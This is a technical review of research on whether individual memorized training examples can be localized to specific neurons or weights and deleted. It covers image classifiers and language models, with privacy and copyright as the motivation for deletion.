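# Locating and deleting individual memorized training examples in neural networks

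## What it means to locate a memorized example

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Most of what the network learns this way is general. For instance, after training on enough labeled photographs, it can label photographs outside the training set. But it also memorizes some training examples, meaning that it gets them right or reproduces them because those specific examples were in its training data. Researchers have tried to find the neurons or weights responsible for a single memorized example, which is called localization, and to delete the example by removing those neurons or weights.

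If a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "truck" in the training set, an image classifier will usually output "truck" for it by the end of training, even though nothing in the picture suggests a truck and every other cat in the set is evidence against that label. Something in the weights must distinguish this cat from the others. The difference might lie in a handful of neurons, and switching them off would make the network label the picture "cat" without otherwise changing its behavior. Or it might lie in small adjustments throughout the network, each of which also affects its outputs for other images.

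What counts as locating a memorized example matters most when somebody wants the example deleted. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) note in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* that language models can repeat private contact details from their training text, and they suggest "neural surgery" on the responsible components as a possible remedy. The obvious alternative is to retrain the whole model without the item. Copyright is another reason to delete memorized text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that, in one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet output 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, although most of the experiments, on eleven in-copyright books, recovered 10% or less.

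### Three notions of memorization

The simplest definition of a memorized example is one with a wrong label that the network has learned to output. General patterns cannot produce the label "truck" for a cat, so a network that outputs it has memorized that example. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) changed the labels of 10% of their training images to a random incorrect class and counted every altered image that the network then fitted as memorized. Experimenters who do this know in advance which examples to look for, but the definition does not cover memorized text such as home addresses and novels, which does not come with wrong labels.

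A more general notion compares networks trained with and without the item. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, by a training algorithm $A$ on a dataset $S$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is a trained network, $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. Suppose we train 100 networks on the full dataset and 97 of them label the cat "truck", then train 100 more without the photograph and only 2 do. The score is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. For an ordinary picture of a truck, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, which gives a score of 0.02, because networks can learn to label it from the other trucks. For a hairless cat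 with the correct label, they might be 0.98 and 0.38, which gives a score of 0.60. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed value such as 0.5. By that standard, the network has memorized the hairless cat's label too, even though it is correct.

Computing this score directly for a whole dataset is impractical. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) calculates that reasonably precise values for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every image compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. They also tried a shortcut, retraining only the last layer on each random subset, but it failed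 completely to detect memorized examples, which suggests that most memorization happens before the last layer.

Feldman argues that good learners memorize so much because natural data has a long tail of rare kinds of example, many of which appear in the training set only once. A single odd example may be a worthless outlier or the sole representative of a kind that will appear again at test time. The learner can't tell which, so it does best to fit both. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found that removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with high memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, against 2.6% for a random set of the same size, so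 deleting exceptions can make a network less accurate. Localization is also of scientific interest apart from deletion, because it bears on how one network combines rules with their exceptions.

The leave-one-out score describes a training procedure and a dataset, averaged over many networks, whereas localization concerns the neurons of one particular network. A high score shows that networks trained this way tend to memorize the example, but not which neurons store it or whether networks trained from different starting weights store it in similar places.

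For text, researchers mostly use a third notion: whether the model can continue a prefix from its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model, given some $k$-token prefix that precedes the string in the training data, produces the string when it always picks the most likely next token. Tokens are the words or word fragments a model reads and writes. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the number, the number is extractable with four words of context. The test needs no retraining, which would be impractical for a large model, but it doesn't compare the model with one trained without the string. A model may continue a predictable passage correctly without having memorized it, so researchers filter such cases out.

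Exact matching is brittle. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested sequences from an existing catalogue of text memorized by Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. A sequence counted as memorized if a model given 32 tokens of it produced the next 32 verbatim. They could not reproduce this result for 10–20% of the sequences. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and they attributed the failures to small numerical differences in hardware and software. Many studies instead accept near-verbatim continuations, usually with a limit on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this approximate memorization in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Chang and colleagues also use a near-verbatim standard.

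### Neurons, weights and ablation

A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, a layer between input and output. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the counterpart is a channel, which is the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it slides across the image. Maini and colleagues use "neuron" for both. A weight is the strength of one connection, and each neuron has many incoming and outgoing weights.

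Ablating a neuron means setting its activation to zero in the trained network, whatever the input. Ablating a single weight likewise means setting it to zero. Some papers call ablation "dropout at test time", after dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random.

Ablation has an especially clear meaning in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Each transformer layer contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Chang and colleagues search only the feed-forward part, because earlier work had treated it as the model's memory. Its input is a vector $x$, and it computes

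$$h=\sigma(Wx),\qquad o=Vh=\sum_i h_i\,v_i,$$

where $W$ and $V$ are tables of weights, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $V$. The output $o$ is thus a sum with one term per neuron. The activation varies with the input and sets the size of the term; the vector $v_i$ is fixed and sets its direction. Ablating neuron $i$ turns $o$ into $o-h_iv_i$. One term drops out, and the rest of the sum stays exactly as it was.

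Removing a neuron has a simple effect only within its layer. The layer's output loses that neuron's term on every input that used to activate it, and a single neuron can contribute to several unrelated features (superposition). Later layers then compute with the altered output, so the final answer may change a lot or not at all. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) ablated a neuron chosen for the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model continued the sentence just as before. Considering only feed-forward neurons is also a choice. Eichin and colleagues found that the parameters with the most influence on memorized text were mostly in the lower layers, in both the attention and feed-forward parts.

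### What "stored here" can mean

Somebody who reports that an item is stored in a certain set of neurons could be claiming any of the following.

- The neurons are sufficient: their activity is enough to produce the recall.
- They are necessary: without them the recall fails.
- They are specific: ablating them harms the target item and leaves other memorized items and general ability intact.
- Ablating them defeats every input that recalls the item, including inputs nobody tried.

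These differ even in a toy case. Suppose a classifier outputs "truck" whenever the truck score exceeds 1, and only three neurons add to that score.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabeled cat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| The same photograph, mirrored | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| An unusual fire engine, labeled "truck" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the cat photograph, A and B are each sufficient to raise the score above 1, so neither is necessary. An experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved. Ablating both changes the answer to "cat", but the fire engine also loses its label because it depends on B, so the pair is not specific. The mirrored photograph is still labeled "truck" because of C. If A and B instead contributed 0.6 each in the first row, both would be necessary and neither would be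 sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two structures as an OR gate and an AND gate. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the copied activations restore a behavior, they were sufficient for it, and if they break a behavior, the activations they replaced were necessary for it. Neither finding implies the other. OR gates occur in some language models, where backup components take over when an experimenter ablates the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

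Redundancy can mislead an experimenter even without such backup. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzes an idealized sum of terms much like the one above. Patching a component shifts the final score in proportion to the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while ablating it shifts the score in proportion to its activation on a single input. Neither quantity limits the other. Khemais constructs pairs of inputs for which patching any single component flips the decision but ablating any single component does not. A claim to have found the neurons therefore means little unless one knows which intervention was used.

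Many parts of a network are necessary for recalling a memorized example but not specific to it, and finding them is uninteresting. For example, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors are necessary for recalling any text, so Chang and colleagues leave them out of the search.

The requirement about every input is the hardest to test, since nobody can try them all. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) puts other text in front of a memorized prefix, in one condition a deliberately irrelevant document, and finds that the model produces some continuations in every context and others only in some. A test with the bare prefix could therefore miss an item that the model still reproduces in other contexts. Hakimi and colleagues aim to suppress a given continuation from a given prefix and do not claim to remove the underlying information. After full deletion, the network would have to match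 one that never trained on the item, which is the comparison already built into Feldman's formula.

Neuroscientists have used similar criteria for longer. They call the physical trace of a memory an engram. According to the review *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, cells that hold part of an engram must be active when the memory forms, necessary for its expression, and sufficient to bring it out when reactivated. Another review, *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory*, adds that they should be a small subset that a distinct memory selectively activates. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, apply the idea to artificial networks, using specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity as mathematical constraints on a component of the weights. However, their image experiments remove whole classes. Erasing the class "cat" without affecting the other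 nine classes of a dataset is a different and probably easier task than erasing a single cat image without affecting the other cats.

Researchers disagree about how many of the four claims can hold for a single item in a trained network. One view is that a few neurons, scattered over several layers, carry each memorized example, so that ablating them removes it with little other effect. Another is that memorized content is spread across many neurons, which also serve other passages and ordinary language. A third is that ordinary training does not separate examples cleanly, so anyone who wants to delete single items later must build in the separation during training, for instance by reserving certain neurons for certain examples.

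## The view that a few neurons carry each memorized example

The main evidence for this view comes from Maini and colleagues, who in 2023 searched an image classifier for the neurons behind individual mislabeled photographs. On average, they had to remove only about five neurons to change the network's answer for a photograph. They were arguing against the earlier idea that networks memorize in their last layers. Much of the later work, including work that disagrees with them, starts from this result.

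### The last-layers hypothesis

The early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to general features such as edges and textures, so one might expect the network to handle exceptions closer to the output. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) supported this idea with a measure called prediction depth. At each layer, the method compares an image's activations with those of the training images and finds the most common label among the 30 most similar. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which that label matches the network's final prediction in every remaining layer. Typical images had low prediction depths, while those whose labels matched only at the output were mislabeled or visually confusing. In a network trained with 40% of its labels randomized, the activations of many mislabeled images resembled those of their true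 class in the earlier layers and those of their assigned class only in later layers.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached the same conclusion by measuring how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using each layer's activations. They trained a VGG-16 network on partly shuffled labels. At the end of training, its early layers still grouped images by true class, but the last few layers abruptly switched to grouping mislabeled images by their wrong labels. The researchers then reset only the final convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. On new images, the resulting network was more than 90% as accurate as the best network they could get by stopping training early. This suggests, but does not prove, that the network stored the wrong labels in that layer.

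### Three tests on layers

Maini and colleagues tested the hypothesis in three ways, mostly on classifiers trained with 10% wrong labels.

Maini and colleagues called their first test gradient accounting. The gradient of the loss (a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels) determines how each training step changes a layer's weights. They computed it separately for the clean and the mislabeled images. If memorization happened in the last layers, mislabeled images should contribute an unusually large share of the gradient there, but no layer stood out. At every layer, the mislabeled images, a tenth of the data, contributed about as much as all the clean images together. The two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

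This evidence is weaker than it looks because training drives the total gradient toward zero, and two contributions that sum to almost zero must be almost equal and opposite, wherever the network stores its exceptions. Gradients also performed poorly in a direct test. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained language models so that only two chosen layers out of twelve could learn the wrong labels, then checked whether various methods could find those layers. The layer that gradients ranked highest was one of those two only a little over 60% of the time.

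Maini and colleagues next tried layer rewinding, a test similar to what Stephenson and colleagues did. They took a fully trained network, returned one layer to its weights from an earlier epoch (one pass through the training data), and counted how many images kept their labels. The network had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by the 30th of 50 epochs, yet rewinding the final layers to a point before then barely affected the wrong labels. Some other layers mattered, and which ones depended on the network and the task. In ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, the third group of layers mattered most for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the fourth group mattered most for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The layers that mattered for mislabeled images also mattered for clean ones.

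It's unclear how to reconcile this with the earlier rewinding result. Stephenson and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 epochs on a dataset with a hundred classes, and their main measure was accuracy on new images, whereas Maini and colleagues counted how many mislabeled images kept their assigned labels. In any case, a layer can be necessary for a wrong label without storing it. The information that distinguishes one mislabeled cat from other cats could lie in earlier layers, with the late layer only passing it on.

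Retraining is the most informative of the three tests. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabeled images returned to nearly 100%. The retraining used none of those images, so the other layers must have held whatever the network needed to give them their wrong labels, which made the reset layer redundant.

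If the wrong labels do not come back, however, the test is inconclusive. Many settings of a layer's weights fit the clean images equally well, but only some of them also work with the information the frozen layers hold about the mislabeled images, and retraining may have ended at a setting that doesn't. Maini and colleagues saw this on MNIST. While they retrained layer 5, accuracy on the mislabeled digits rose above 70% and then fell below 10% by the end. The peak proves that the other layers held the information, but someone who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that layer 5 stored it.

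Even after a success, the reset layer may have held a redundant copy of the exception. The test therefore refutes the claim that only the last layers hold the wrong labels, but it can't show that those layers hold none of the information.

The result also holds for language. Dankers and Titov mislabeled 15% of the training examples in twelve text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or grammar, and applied the same retraining test to four small language models. They also swapped in layers from models trained on the correct labels. In most cases, changing any single layer removed less than 15% as much of the memorization as changing all twelve layers. In two tasks they examined closely, they had to change seven to ten layers to undo the memorization completely. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, though late layers became more important in tasks where the model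 generalized better.

They also offer an explanation for what Baldock and Stephenson had seen. They tracked how far each mislabeled example's activations had moved, at each layer, from the center of its true class toward the center of the assigned one. The movement was gradual and began in the first layers. Replacing the lower six layers stopped it in every task, while replacing the upper six stopped it in only a few. A measure that records when an example finally crosses from its true class to the assigned one will therefore point to a late layer even if most of the movement happened earlier.

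More recent work suggests that the last layer is an especially bad place to intervene. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels. They then simplified one layer at a time, keeping only the directions of weight change that affected the network's outputs most on average. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on photographs but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so nothing they removed there affected only the memorized images.

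### Searching for the neurons behind one image

Even if no single layer holds the wrong labels, a small set of neurons spread across layers might. For each image, Maini and colleagues looked for such a set by removing neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed.

1. Add random noise to the image five times and average the network's outputs over the five noisy copies.
2. Use gradients to estimate, for every neuron in every layer, how much it helps the network's answer on this image compared with its answers on other images.
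3. Set the highest-scoring neuron to zero.
4. Repeat with the reduced network until it gives the image a different label.

The score in step 2 selects neuron $j$ of layer $l$ by

$$(l,j)^{*}=\arg\max_{l,j}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_l}\Big(\ell(\bar F(x_i),y_i)-\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{L}(S,\bar F)\Big)\Big]_j .$$

Here $\bar F$ is the network with its outputs averaged over the noisy copies, $\theta_l$ are the weights of layer $l$, $\ell$ is the loss on the target image $x_i$ with its training label $y_i$, and $\mathcal{L}(S,\bar F)/n$ is the average loss over the training set, estimated in practice from a random batch. The search is designed to raise the loss on the target while keeping the average loss low. Without the second term, it would often choose neurons that the network needs for every image, such as a basic edge detector in the first layer. Removing those would also change the predicted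 label, but would reveal nothing about this image.

The noise guards against a problem known from adversarial examples. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and a search guided by gradients is good at finding such weaknesses. It might find neurons whose removal happens to change the network's classification of this exact grid of pixels. Averaging over noisy copies requires the removal to work for slightly different versions of the image too.

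Maini and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, and averaged the number of neurons removed for each image over more than 30 training runs. The search removed an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabeled images and 15.7 for clean ones. For more than 90% of the mislabeled images, removing fewer than 10 was enough. The removed neurons were spread over several layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of image. Because a greedy search can miss a smaller set that would also work, 5.1 is, if anything, an overestimate of the number that must be removed.

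However, these neurons are whole channels, which are quite large. The ResNet-9 in one later study has 1,120 channels, and each channel in its last layer has about 2,300 weights. If Maini and colleagues' network was a similar size, five channels would be less than half a percent of the total but could include more than ten thousand weights.

Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabeled images than after those for clean images. Specialized neurons for wrong labels would explain this, but so could the number of neurons removed, which was about 5 for mislabeled images and about 16 for clean ones. Removing more neurons usually does more damage whatever they are for, so comparing equal numbers of removals would have been fairer. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of damage to other memorized images, because nine tenths of the training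 set is clean. A removal that also erased a third of the other wrong labels would lower it by only about 3 percentage points.

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the count could detect labeling errors, flagging an image as mislabeled if few removals changed the network's prediction. The AUC was 0.89, so a randomly chosen mislabeled image had a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Two existing methods, based on how late the network learns an image and how quickly it forgets one, scored 0.87 and 0.93 respectively.

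Some later findings also link memorization to small parts of a network, though for groups of examples rather than individual ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studies minority examples, which break a pattern that holds for most of the training data. Adding random noise to one to three critical neurons changed accuracy on groups of these examples, and the critical neurons lay in several early layers. In language models, Eichin and colleagues stopped the recall of a sample of memorized sequences by ablating a tiny fraction of the parameters. This suggests that the sequences share those parameters, so it doesn't support the idea that each sequence has its own.

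Maini and colleagues report the neuron search only for mislabeled examples in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated the layer tests on other networks and datasets, and on correctly labeled but atypical images, which networks trained without them get right less than half the time. Retraining any layer on typical images alone restored 100% accuracy on the atypical ones. They concluded that this kind of memorization is more dispersed than the memorization of wrong labels. This matters for deletion because private or copyrighted items are rarely mislabeled.

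### The decision-margin objection

The gap between 5.1 and 15.7 could also arise because the network's predictions of wrong labels are less robust, so that less damage is enough to change them, however many neurons are involved.

A classifier gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. The output margin is the gap between the top two scores. An image with a small margin lies near the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. Suppose 100 neurons each raise or lower the score for "truck" by one point relative to "cat".

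| Image | Neurons pushing toward "truck" | Neurons pushing toward "cat" | Margin for "truck" | Removals needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary truck | 57 | 43 | 14 | 15 |
| A cat mislabeled "truck" | 52 | 48 | 4 | 5 |

The search would need 5 removals for the cat and 15 for the truck, almost exactly what Maini and colleagues found. But all 100 neurons contribute to both answers, and no small group stores the cat's label. Removing any 5 of the 52 neurons that push toward "truck" would change the answer for the cat. The number of removals in this example depends only on the margin.

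Mislabeled images probably have small margins. Baldock and colleagues found that the later a network settles on its answer for an image, the smaller the image's margin, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation was −0.69 for the input margin, the smallest change to the image that would alter the answer. These results are for test images, but mislabeled training images are among those that settle latest. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the boundary gradually moves past images that the network used to get wrong, and stays very close to those it has only just passed. Networks fit wrong labels late, so the boundary has had less time to move away from mislabeled images.

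The controls that Maini and colleagues report address other problems. Subtracting the average loss steers the search away from neurons needed to classify every image, and averaging over more than 30 training runs makes it unlikely that the gap is a fluke of one network. Adding noise guards against adversarial weak spots, but it could make the margin problem worse. A mislabeled photograph is surrounded by similar pictures with a different label, so noise may weaken the network's prediction of the wrong label more than it would weaken the prediction for an ordinary, correctly labeled image. The success at detecting labeling errors doesn't resolve the margin problem either, because if mislabeled images have small margins, a count that merely tracked the margin would detect them too.

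A comparison at equal margins is missing. One could pair each mislabeled image with a clean one that the network classifies with the same margin, measured on the same noisy copies, and run the search on both. If the mislabeled images still needed a third as many removals, their labels would depend on fewer neurons for some reason other than the margin. If the gap disappeared, the margin would explain the original result. It would also help to remove neurons chosen for a different mislabeled image. Neurons that really stored one image's label should have little effect on another's, but in the table's example, neurons chosen for a different image would often work just as well.

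It also helps to check which label the network gives the image after the removal. If removal erases the exception and leaves general knowledge intact, the network should label the mislabeled cat "cat", whereas general damage could lead to any label. Maini and colleagues stop the search at any change of label, so their counts don't distinguish the two cases.

Bernstein and colleagues looked at this, although they removed directions in weight space instead of neurons. Working on one image at a time, they calculated which weight changes would most affect the network's output on that image, and removed up to nine of those directions. Mislabeled images lost their labels more easily than clean ones did, and the network assigned them to their true class more often than it kept the wrong label. The edits for mislabeled images were also specific. After they removed nine directions chosen for one mislabeled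 image, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabeled images their assigned labels. Edits for noise images were less specific, and removing nine directions for one of them cut accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 75.6%.

This is better evidence than the neuron counts that a network can lose one wrong label and keep the others. However, Bernstein and colleagues did not match margins either, and they caution that this kind of editing does not support the fine-grained deletion that unlearning requires. The result also doesn't show that only a few neurons are involved. Moving along a single direction in weight space can change every weight in a layer slightly, so information about one image could be separable from the rest and still be spread over all the neurons.

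The margin objection hardly matters if the only goal is to stop the network from giving a photograph its wrong label, because removing five channels does that, whatever the reason. But the search stops as soon as the label changes, when the image has only just crossed the boundary. In the table's example, 47 of the 52 neurons that pushed the cat toward "truck" remain after the removal. A little more training, or a slightly different version of the photograph, might bring the wrong label back.

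Maini and colleagues used their result to design example-tied dropout, a training method that assigns memorization to neurons chosen in advance.

### Neurons that respond to one image

One can also start from the neurons and ask whether any of them respond mainly to a single training image. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, introduced a measure of this called UnitMem. They studied self-supervised encoders, which learn to turn images into useful vectors without any labels, often by giving altered copies of the same image similar vectors. With no labels there is nothing to flip, so the greedy search doesn't apply. For a neuron $u$ they define

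$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the training image that excites it most, taken over ten altered copies of that image (crops, flips and color changes), and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the other images. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single image and is silent otherwise scores 1. If the favorite image produces an activation of 9 and the rest average 1, the score is 8/10 = 0.8.

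Every layer, including the first, had high-scoring neurons, although average scores rose somewhat with depth. Wang and colleagues compared encoders trained with and without particular images to identify the 50 that one encoder had memorized most and the 50 it had memorized least. Scores averaged 0.51 in the first layer and 0.52 in the last on the most memorized images, and 0.24 and 0.25 on the least memorized. The highest-scoring tenth of neurons in the last layer, 26 in all, each responded most strongly to one of just 15 images. Ten of these images had one neuron each, and the most memorized image had five.

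A neuron might score high because it detects a feature that few images share, such as a wheel. To check this, Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores using only pictures of trucks, planes and cars, nearly all of which have wheels. A wheel detector would respond to almost all of these pictures and score low, but some neurons still scored very high. Wheel detection therefore can't explain their scores, but another rare feature might. For example, a neuron that detects an unusual texture could respond much more strongly to one training image than to the others, yet respond just as strongly to a new image with the same texture.

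Networks trained with labels, the kind Maini and colleagues searched, showed a different pattern. Most neurons in their deeper layers responded more to whole classes than to single images. So the five or so neurons whose removal changes an image's wrong label may be ordinary class neurons whose combined effect happens to be enough to decide the label, rather than neurons that respond mainly to that image.

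UnitMem records what a neuron responds to, but a neuron can respond strongly to an image without being needed to recall it. Wang and colleagues' ablation results suggest that high-scoring neurons also contribute to the encoder's general performance. They removed 10% of the neurons in an encoder and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier using its output on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6% when they removed the lowest-scoring neurons, to 56.8% when they removed random ones, and to 49.2% when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They take this as confirmation that memorization helps the encoder generalize. It is also a problem for deleting single images, because removing the neurons most sensitive to individual images reduced accuracy the most.

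*Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) applies UnitMem to models that generate images piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The location of the high-scoring neurons depended on the model's design. In VAR, which draws a coarse image first and then refines it, they were in early layers at the coarse stages and in deeper layers at the fine ones. In RAR, which predicts an image one token at a time, they were mostly in the middle and later layers. For diffusion models, another kind of image generator, *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to search for memorization neurons.

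Kasliwal and colleagues then tested whether these neurons matter for recall. They gave each model the first part of training images and counted how many it completed almost exactly. They repeated the count after halving the weights of the highest-scoring neurons, and measured image quality with FID, a standard distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

| Model | Neurons weakened | Training images recovered | FID |
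|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | none | 672 | 1.97 |
| VAR-d30 | top 10% | 110 | 2.58 |
| RAR-XXL | none | 75 | 1.48 |
| RAR-XXL | top 1% | 68 | 3.21 |
| RAR-XXL | top 5% | 26 | 5.12 |
| RAR-XXL | top 10% | 13 | 7.3 |

The VAR result is impressive, with 84% fewer images recovered and only a small loss in quality. But the intervention weakens a tenth of the neurons, which is a lot, and it targets all memorized images at once. The paper also reports no comparison with weakening randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop depends on UnitMem picking the right ones. Oddly, setting the weights to zero brought no significant benefit, though one would expect it to work at least as well as halving them if the neurons held the images.

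The RAR figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that a few neurons carry each image. The top 1% of neurons should be the ones most specific to single training images. Weakening these neurons made the FID more than double, but the model still reproduced 68 of the 75 images.

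## The view that memorized content is spread out and shared

The RAR figures make more sense if many neurons contribute to each image and the same neurons also contribute to other images, as the opposing view holds. The sharing is a more serious obstacle to deletion than the spreading, because an item spread over many weights may still be separable from the rest.

Two studies of small language models from 2024 made the main early case for this view.

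### Rebuilding a passage from scattered cues

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared models trained on particular passages with near-identical control models trained without them. They took saved intermediate versions of Pythia and continued training each one twice on the same data, inserting the passages at regular intervals in the second run only. The passages came from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected, so the control models had never been trained on them.

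Memorization depended on how good the model already was. Versions from later in training memorized longer stretches from the same number of repetitions. Passages with their tokens shuffled were usually harder to memorize than the originals, but if the model stored each text under a unique key, odd combinations of tokens should have been at least as easy to memorize. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the "memorized" tokens, so those tokens need no storage.

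Huang and colleagues then traced which parts of the prompt each memorized token depended on. Using activation patching, they replaced the vector at one position and layer with one from unrelated text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorized token. Some tokens depended on the prompt, often on its rarer words, while others depended on nearby grammar, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one. No single internal state of the prompt determined the whole passage. They concluded that the model stores information about some of the tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary language modeling.

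This is a plausible reading, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers left the tokens already produced in place, so the model could have recalled each memorized token from the one before it. Replacing one vector at a time also misses any cue that is present at two positions. More importantly, the experiment concerns positions in the text, and the same weights process every position, so the model could still use a handful of neurons to recall a passage whose cues are scattered over fifty tokens.

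Their next experiment comes closer to the weights. The two models were so alike that internal vectors could move between them: copying the last layer's output from the memorizing model into the control produced the memorized token 85% of the time. For each layer, they compared copying the output of its feed-forward or attention part with copying only the input and letting the control model's own weights do the computation. They measured

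$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorized token after receiving the part's input, its output, or neither. If the three shares were 34%, 50% and 10%, $R$ would be 24/40, or 60%, so weights that had never seen the passage would be doing 60% of that part's work. In most layers $R$ was above 50%.

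The exceptions give the rival view some support. $R$ was only about 30% in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4, and Huang and colleagues think these parts probably store memorized information. A high $R$ elsewhere is also compatible with storage in a small set of neurons. Training on the passage might have altered only three neurons in each layer, which is roughly what Maini and colleagues would predict. The experiment does show that recall relies largely on general machinery. Deleting the passages need not change that machinery, since the control model has it too but lacks the passages.

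Another of their experiments is consistent with this. With its attention weights frozen, a model still memorized 40 tokens of a passage on average, about 80% of what it memorized with all its weights trainable, when the passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples. When the passage appeared once in every 50,000, the model with frozen attention weights memorized nothing. So the model can largely reuse its existing attention patterns, but its feed-forward weights have to change.

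Huang and colleagues also tested deletion on passages memorized by GPT-Neo 125M, another small open model. They tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the passage; sparse fine-tuning, which does the same but changes only 0.1% of the weights; and pruning 0.1% of the neurons. They then prompted each edited model with about 1,000 variants of the original 50-token prompt, made by shifting its start or end or by replacing words with similar ones. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that still matched the memorized text.

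| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the variants, these are the longest matches across all the prompts tried, so they are almost certain to exceed the match for a single prompt. The longest match is still the right measure, because a deletion has to survive whichever prompt somebody uses. After neuron pruning, one model no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet when given its first three lines, but finished it correctly when given a few more. Pruning held up best overall, but often left the model repeating itself on the altered prompts.

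These failures count against the methods, but they are weaker evidence about how memorized content is stored. Each method targeted only one prompt and was not designed to find whatever the other prompts rely on.

### Low layers and one attention head

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They collected 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens, and 12,422 for which it got at most the first 10 tokens right. Memorization involved many layers and components, but the gradients for memorized paragraphs were concentrated in the lower layers, while those for the other paragraphs were larger in the higher layers.

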